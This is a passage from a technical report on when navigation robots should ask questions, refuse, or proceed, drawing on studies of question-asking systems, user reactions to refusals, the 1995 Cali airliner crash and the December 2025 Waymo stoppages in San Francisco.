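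### How researchers price a question

Two navigation systems are designed to limit how much they ask. Both look for one particular object among others of the same type. This resembles the case of two printers in a seminar room, except that the robot has no map and has to search.

Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation*, built AIUTA, which starts from a request as short as "Find the picture". When the robot detects a picture, AIUTA does the following:

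1. A vision-language model describes the picture and answers follow-up questions about its details.
2. The model then checks each detail by answering "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The software measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the three answers, and a language model removes the uncertain details.
3. The language model scores how well the remaining description matches what the user has revealed so far.
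4. If the score is 7 or more, the robot stops and reports success. If it is below 5, the robot searches elsewhere without asking. Otherwise, it asks the user a question.

The measure in step 2 is the entropy of the three probabilities divided by its maximum:

u = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3.

The uncertainty score u is 0 if one answer has all the probability and 1 if the three answers are equally likely. Taioli and colleagues treat an answer as uncertain if u is above 0.75. Their method keeps the detail when the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which give a u of 0.58, and removes it when they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which give 0.86.

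In *Ask When It Pays*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) assign an explicit penalty to each question. At every step, their system, TANDEM, shows a vision-language model the penalties, the known facts and how many of its ten questions are left. The model then decides whether to ask, move or stop. The prompt includes advice to ask early about the object's appearance and room, about direction at a confusing junction, and for confirmation when a likely object is in view. The system does not calculate the expected benefit of a question, so the timing depends on the model's judgement.

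| Question about | Price |
|---|---|
| The object's appearance | 0.182 |
| The room or area | 0.162 |
| The direction or route | 0.240 |
| Whether a visible object is the right one | 0.103 |

A failed search scores 0, and a successful one scores e^(−p), where p is the total penalty for the questions the robot asked. A successful search scores 1 if the robot asked nothing. If it asked one question each about the room, the direction and a visible object, p is 0.505 and the score is 0.60.

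The penalties for asking are based on 18,385 navigation instructions, dialogues and object descriptions. A small language model rated how much each kind of information would narrow a search, and Zhao and colleagues gave the more informative kinds a higher penalty. This is reasonable for measuring how much a robot achieves on its own, but the penalties do not measure the user's effort. Confirmation has the lowest penalty, yet a user in another room would have to look at the robot's camera image to give it. Telling the robot that the printer is in the study has a higher penalty but takes only a second. An operator should therefore not use these penalties as the cost of asking in the threshold rules.

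In the results below, TANDEM is compared with the same system running without asking questions, and AIUTA with VLFM, the search method it builds on. To succeed, TANDEM had to finish within 1.5 metres of the object, while AIUTA had to stop within 0.25 metres of a point from which the object was visible.

| System and test set | Questions per search | Success without asking | Success with asking |
|---|---|---|---|
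| TANDEM, easy | 2.32 | 24.5% | 39.0% |
| TANDEM, medium | 3.13 | 17.0% | 35.8% |
| TANDEM, hard | 5.33 | 17.8% | 31.0% |
| AIUTA, object types seen in the source dataset's training set | 1.67 | 0.4% | 7.4% |
| AIUTA, synonyms for those types | 1.36 | 0% | 14.4% |
| AIUTA, new object types | 1.13 | 0% | 6.7% |

AIUTA's question counts cover only successful searches, and at least 85% of its searches failed. The counts therefore leave out the questions that users answered in failed searches, and those questions probably annoy users most.

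Across all 500 searches, TANDEM asked an average of 3.57 questions per search and raised success from 20.0% to 35.3%. That is about 23 questions for each additional success, compared with 2.7 for each additional correct plan in KnowNo's kitchen trials. KnowNo's user resolved the uncertainty by picking from a short list, whereas most of the answers TANDEM received only narrowed the search.

Many questions turned out to be unnecessary, so a robot that asks constantly may be bothering people without making better choices. When Zhao and colleagues let an older system, GTA, ask freely, it asked 8.25 questions per search and succeeded 26.7% of the time. Under TANDEM's rules, it asked 3.44 and succeeded 26.0% of the time. In a separate test, AIUTA's rule against asking about poor matches cut the average from 4.6 questions to 1.68, and success rose from 9.9% to 14.5%.

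Whether TANDEM's questions were worth asking depends on what counts as a burden on the user. TANDEM scored 21.4% after deductions for its questions. Zhao and colleagues report 14.2% for the version without questions, but their formula deducts nothing if the robot asks nothing, so the score should equal the plain success rate of 20.0%. That version received a full description of the object at the start. Counting the description as one appearance question and one room question would give 14.2%, which may be how they arrived at the figure.

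If the effort of writing the opening description is not counted, asking questions brings little benefit. When success means finishing within 3 metres, asking scores 40.8%, compared with 49.2% without questions. Taioli and colleagues regard a long opening description as a burden on the user, which is why AIUTA starts with so little description. An operator who agrees should count the time users spend on the first request as well as the time they spend answering questions.

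### Users who always know the answer

The "user" in both studies' main tests is software with access to the right answer. In TANDEM's tests, it answers from the simulator's record of the object, and it replies "yes" to a request for confirmation only if the object in view is the right one and within 3 metres. AIUTA's simulated user is a vision-language model with a clear image of the object, and Taioli and colleagues say they assume the user knows every detail and answers truthfully.

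They also tested AIUTA with 20 people, in two searches each. The robot succeeded in 17 of the 40 searches, as it did with the simulated user, and asked 1.29 questions per successful search instead of 1.10. But each person had a picture of the object, and the researchers had selected searches in which the robot could detect it. The simulated user is evidently a fair substitute for a well-informed person, but not necessarily for someone who knows much less, such as a visitor who has been told to collect something from "the printer upstairs".

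Unreliable answers greatly reduce the value of asking. With the costs used earlier (W = 20R, and 0.2R for a question), if the user's answer is wrong one time in five, asking and then following the answer costs 0.2R + 0.2 × 20R = 4.2R on average. Refusing costs at most R. The gate should therefore check a place the user names the same way it checks one the model proposes.

The simulated user in the guide dog study was also unlikely to accept a wrong suggestion, because it was prompted to want one place and to show no interest in any other. Real users may accept wrong suggestions more often.

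### How people respond to a refusal

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites earlier findings that people talking with language models considered brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. It also suggests that an occasional refusal may come across as caution, while repeated ones may make the system seem incompetent. If that is also true of robots, each false refusal does more harm than the last, and people could stop using a robot with a strict gate even if every refusal looked reasonable.

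*When Robots Say No* (2025) tested refusals by robots, using short written scenarios about unsafe commands. Participants rated three responses: obeying, refusing out of concern for people, and refusing while proposing a safer alternative. They judged the refusal with an alternative safest and the refusal that expressed concern most empathetic. This gives some support to offering alternatives, but the study did not include a bare refusal, so it cannot show how much the alternative itself added. People may also accept a refusal more readily when obeying would hurt somebody than when the robot is only unsure of the goal location.

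Doing nothing is a poor way to fail closed. In an online study of robot failures, *REX* (2024) found that participants gave higher trust scores to a robot that tried to repair its failure than to one that did nothing. One comment described the inactive robot as making the user feel disregarded. A robot that withholds a goal and stays silent could leave the same impression, even though it has prevented a wrong trip.

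Wrong trips probably damage trust too. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) examined robot errors in construction-style tasks and found that an apology restored trust only partly. The apology improved how people felt about communicating with the robot more than it improved their belief in its abilities. Even two errors made participants less willing to give the robot further work. The study recommends that a robot start checking its work or asking for confirmation after repeated errors. A navigation gate could apply this by using a stricter threshold after a reported wrong trip. The study measured the effect of errors but not of refusals, so it cannot show which damages trust more.

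Another risk of refusing with alternatives is that users accept whatever the robot offers. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) varied a robot's competence and how attentive it was to the participant. Of the participants with an attentive but less competent robot, 68% reported high trust in it, compared with 72% of those with an attentive and competent one. Participants rated the less competent robots lower on competence, so many trusted a robot whose weaknesses were visible. Users given a polite list of three places could likewise accept one because the robot seems helpful. This is most dangerous for a blind user or a first-time visitor, who may have no other way to judge the list.

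None of these studies had people use both a navigation robot that guesses and one that refuses and offers alternatives. An operator could compare the two by staging requests for missing and duplicated places and timing how long each person takes to reach the right place. Some of the lists of alternatives should contain only wrong places and "none of these". The share of people who still choose a place would show how often offering alternatives leads to a wrong trip.

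## Incidents in service

All the studies described so far used staged situations. Two well-documented incidents in ordinary service show how each default can fail. In 1995, an airliner's flight computer steered towards the wrong radio beacon because a pilot had confirmed it without checking. In December 2025, driverless taxis in San Francisco stopped in traffic while waiting for remote staff to confirm that they could cross a junction.

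### A beacon called R

American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757 flown by two trained pilots from Miami, hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, on the night of 20 December 1995, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official investigation by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, attributes the crash mainly to the crew, who had not prepared properly for the approach and did not abandon it when they became confused. Selecting the wrong navigation beacon was one of the errors that led to the crash.

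The flight was late, and the crew accepted a controller's offer of a more direct landing on a runway they had not planned to use. Their paper chart used the letter R for Rozo, a beacon near that runway. In the flight computer's database, R meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá about 130 miles away.

The Colombian government had given the identifier R to both the Romeo and Rozo beacons. Jeppesen Sanderson, which compiled the database and printed the chart, followed an industry standard that did not allow duplicate identifiers in the database. It gave R to Romeo because Bogotá is the larger city, and filed Rozo under its full name.

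Investigators later reconstructed the steps on a simulator:

1. A pilot typed R into the flight computer.
2. The computer listed 12 beacons with that identifier, nearest first. Romeo was at the top and Rozo was not on the list.
3. When the pilot chose Romeo, a dashed white line appeared on the map display, pointing off its edge to the east-northeast.
4. When the pilot pressed the button to execute the change, the line turned solid magenta and the aircraft turned left, towards Romeo.

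The aircraft flew east for about a minute, still descending, before the crew corrected the goal and turned back towards the runway. By then a ridge was in the way, and the aircraft hit it. A robot that discovers it has gone the wrong way has a milder version of this problem, because it has to plan its return from a place where it was never meant to be.

### Who checked the goal

The flight computer displayed a list of beacons for a person to choose from instead of selecting one itself, much like a refusal with alternatives. But the correct beacon was missing from the list, and sorting by distance put a plausible wrong one first. Aeronautica Civil describes picking the first entry as a logical assumption.

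The airline's procedures required a pilot to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before executing a change of course. The pilots did neither, and the computer still carried out the command. A missing approval is a no-verdict case, so the written rule was fail-closed but the computer was fail-open. Liu and colleagues found the same gap between rules in a prompt and rules that software enforces.

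Tuning in to identify the beacon would not have helped, because both beacons transmitted the Morse letter R on the same frequency. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter from the US accident investigators to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), points to two cues that did differ, the coordinates and the line on the map display. The coordinates take time to compare, while the line is easier to use. The crew had access to both cues but used neither under time pressure, whereas in the cases where a planner silently moves a robot's goal, such evidence is not available.

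The computer already had a route to Cali, so its software could have made a similar comparison during the descent and flagged a beacon 130 miles from the airport. The same test would wrongly flag many distant beacons earlier in a flight, so a designer would have to limit it to the approach.

Unlike an airliner, a robot usually has no crew to notice a strange turn, but it can stop while somebody sorts out the problem. The same failure can still happen in a robot because it did not depend on flying. The airliner's software turned a short name into the wrong position, and every later component worked correctly on that position. In trials by Abaza and colleagues, a robot made the same kind of error when it took "the H sign" to mean a stop sign.

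### What changed afterwards

The main change after the Flight 965 crash addressed collisions with terrain rather than confusion over beacon names. According to the FAA's accident summary, *Boeing 757-223*, the crash led regulators to require terrain awareness systems, which compare the aircraft's position with a terrain database and warn the crew earlier. Flight 965's older system gave about 13 seconds' warning. The FAA credits the newer systems with a large fall in crashes into terrain.

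An aircraft with a terrain system can still fly safely to the wrong beacon. The system works roughly like obstacle avoidance on a robot. In the threshold formula, it lowers W, the loss from a wrong trip, but not the probability of one.

The NTSB also asked the FAA to warn pilots about shared identifiers and tell them they must verify the identity and coordinates of waypoints at all times. It wanted charts and computer displays to match as closely as possible, and it wanted Jeppesen Sanderson to be required to tell airlines about every difference until they did. The problem extended beyond Cali, as investigators had found 28 beacons outside the United States identified only as R.

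Matching the names is probably a better remedy than warning crews, because the crash gives strong reason to doubt that warnings work. In 1992, a Thai Airways crew flew into a mountain near Kathmandu while trying to work out their position from the flight computer. American Airlines used that accident in training that reached more than 95% of its pilots, probably including the two on flight 965. Aeronautica Civil concluded that telling crews about the danger of relying too much on automation was not enough.

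A building operator can apply this by using one name for each room on its door, in the staff directory and in the robot's map. If two rooms must share a name, a search for it should return both. A notice asking users to check the destination offers much weaker protection, especially when they are in a hurry.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

The opposite failure occurred during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The cut darkened traffic lights across the city and at one point affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

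Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. On the day of the outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The outage caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, and in some cases the delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

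When the lights failed, they created uncertainty about the junction, but the passengers' destinations remained clear. The case is still relevant to a navigation gate because it shows what can happen when a machine holds its position until somebody confirms the next move.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and reports that they worked in smaller outages. This is a sensible fail-closed rule for a single car on an ordinary day, because the car waits only briefly while a person resolves the uncertainty. During the power cut, however, many cars faced the same uncertainty at once and all depended on the same group of helpers.

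### How a queue of questions grows

Suppose a fleet of 500 vehicles shares 10 remote helpers, and each helper takes 30 seconds to answer a request. The helpers can answer 20 requests a minute. If each vehicle sends one request per hour of driving, the helpers receive about eight a minute and waits are short.

If each vehicle requests help after every 10 minutes of driving, 500 moving vehicles would send 50 requests a minute, but the helpers can answer only 20. Waiting vehicles don't send new requests, so the queue stops growing once 300 vehicles are waiting and the 200 still driving send 20 requests a minute. Each waiting vehicle then stands still for about 15 minutes.

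| Helpers | Driving time between questions | Vehicles standing still | Time until an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 minutes | About 4 | 30 seconds |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 20 | 10 minutes | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| 10 | 20 minutes | 100 | 5 minutes |

Doubling the staff or halving the number of questions would get 200 more vehicles moving. A test with one vehicle would not show this, because the helper is always free. The example is also optimistic because it leaves out traffic, and a stopped vehicle can block others that don't need help.

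Waymo has not published how many requests its cars made, how many cars stopped or how long they waited, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with real figures. The 7,000 crossings show that the cars usually coped, but they don't help much here because the count excludes attempts that ended in a long wait.

The backlog may not be the whole explanation. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the helpers' suggestions, or that the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account best fits the third possibility. But Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which Waymo's account does not mention.

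More helpers would shorten a queue, but they cannot reach a car that has no signal. A robot that relies on remote confirmation therefore needs a rule for a lost connection as well as one for a slow answer.

### When stopping is the hazard

Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane has reached a safe state. The engineering standard for automated driving uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Smith has argued for four years that the definition needs a minimum requirement, so that not every stop qualifies. In his view, a car that waits for help in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than one that keeps moving safely or reaches an acceptable stopping place.

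The same test is useful indoors, and it strengthens the case for exempting a few waiting places from the gate's check. If a robot needed permission to leave a lift doorway, its request would join the same queue.

Some of the taxis were also blocking one another. Smith points out that clearing such a jam may require releasing particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent. If robots in a narrow corridor are helped on a first-come, first-served basis, a helper could answer the robot at the back while the one in front still blocks its way.

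Waymo gave its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". In effect, this moved the default towards fail-open for one known cause of doubt only. That is more defensible than removing the confirmation requests altogether, since a dark signal is much easier to explain during a known outage than on a normal day. But police officers directed traffic at some junctions that weekend, and a car that applied the four-way stop rule there without hesitating could fail to follow an officer's signals.

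The theory of asking gives another reason to change the rule under load. The range of probabilities in which asking is the best choice narrows as Q, the loss from asking a question, rises. It disappears when Q reaches WR/(W + R), where W is the loss from a wrong trip and R is the loss from a false refusal. If W is 20R, that happens at about 0.95R. Once the delay makes asking as bad as a false refusal, the robot should go or refuse without joining the queue.

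Unlike the taxis at the junction, a navigation robot can ask the person who requested the trip, so robots don't have to share a queue for help. This works for choosing between two printers, but not for an unattended delivery or a user who doesn't know the building. A fleet that sends all its questions to one reception desk would have the same problem as the taxis in San Francisco as soon as a map update failed, or during a fire like the one in the evacuation test, when every robot might need an answer at once.

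### Why wrong destinations are hard to count

Flight 965 shows that a person can confirm a wrong goal from a list and that a correctly working machine will then head for it, while the San Francisco incidents show that waiting for confirmation can obstruct a city's streets. Neither case shows how often such failures happen. Estimating that would require the number of trips on which they could have happened, including the many on which somebody noticed a wrong beacon in time.

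The two incidents also became public because of their consequences. If a robot leaves a visitor at the wrong seminar room, the visitor will probably walk to the right one, and no investigator will hear of it. Comparing the death toll at Cali with the traffic jams in San Francisco would therefore be a poor way to choose a default.

Public reporting systems provide little information about robots going to the wrong destination, because they generally record events that caused harm. In the United States, for example, the road-safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but this requirement doesn't cover a car that drives to the wrong address without crashing. Workplace safety rules similarly focus on injuries. An accident description may mention a wrong destination, but these systems don't count wrong destinations as a separate category.

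At Cali, investigators nearly lost the evidence of the wrong goal. The flight recorder did not store the beacons the pilots selected or what they typed into the computer. Investigators recovered the route from memory chips on a single circuit card. The other electronic parts they collected had no non-volatile memory or were too badly damaged. Aeronautica Civil recommended that the FAA consider requiring flight recorders to store the crew's entries.

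Robot operators can keep that record from the start. For each request, the log should store the user's words, the places the robot offered, the one it selected, who or what approved it, and the gate's decision with the reason for it. A log of only goal poses and successful arrivals doesn't show whether the robot went where people asked.
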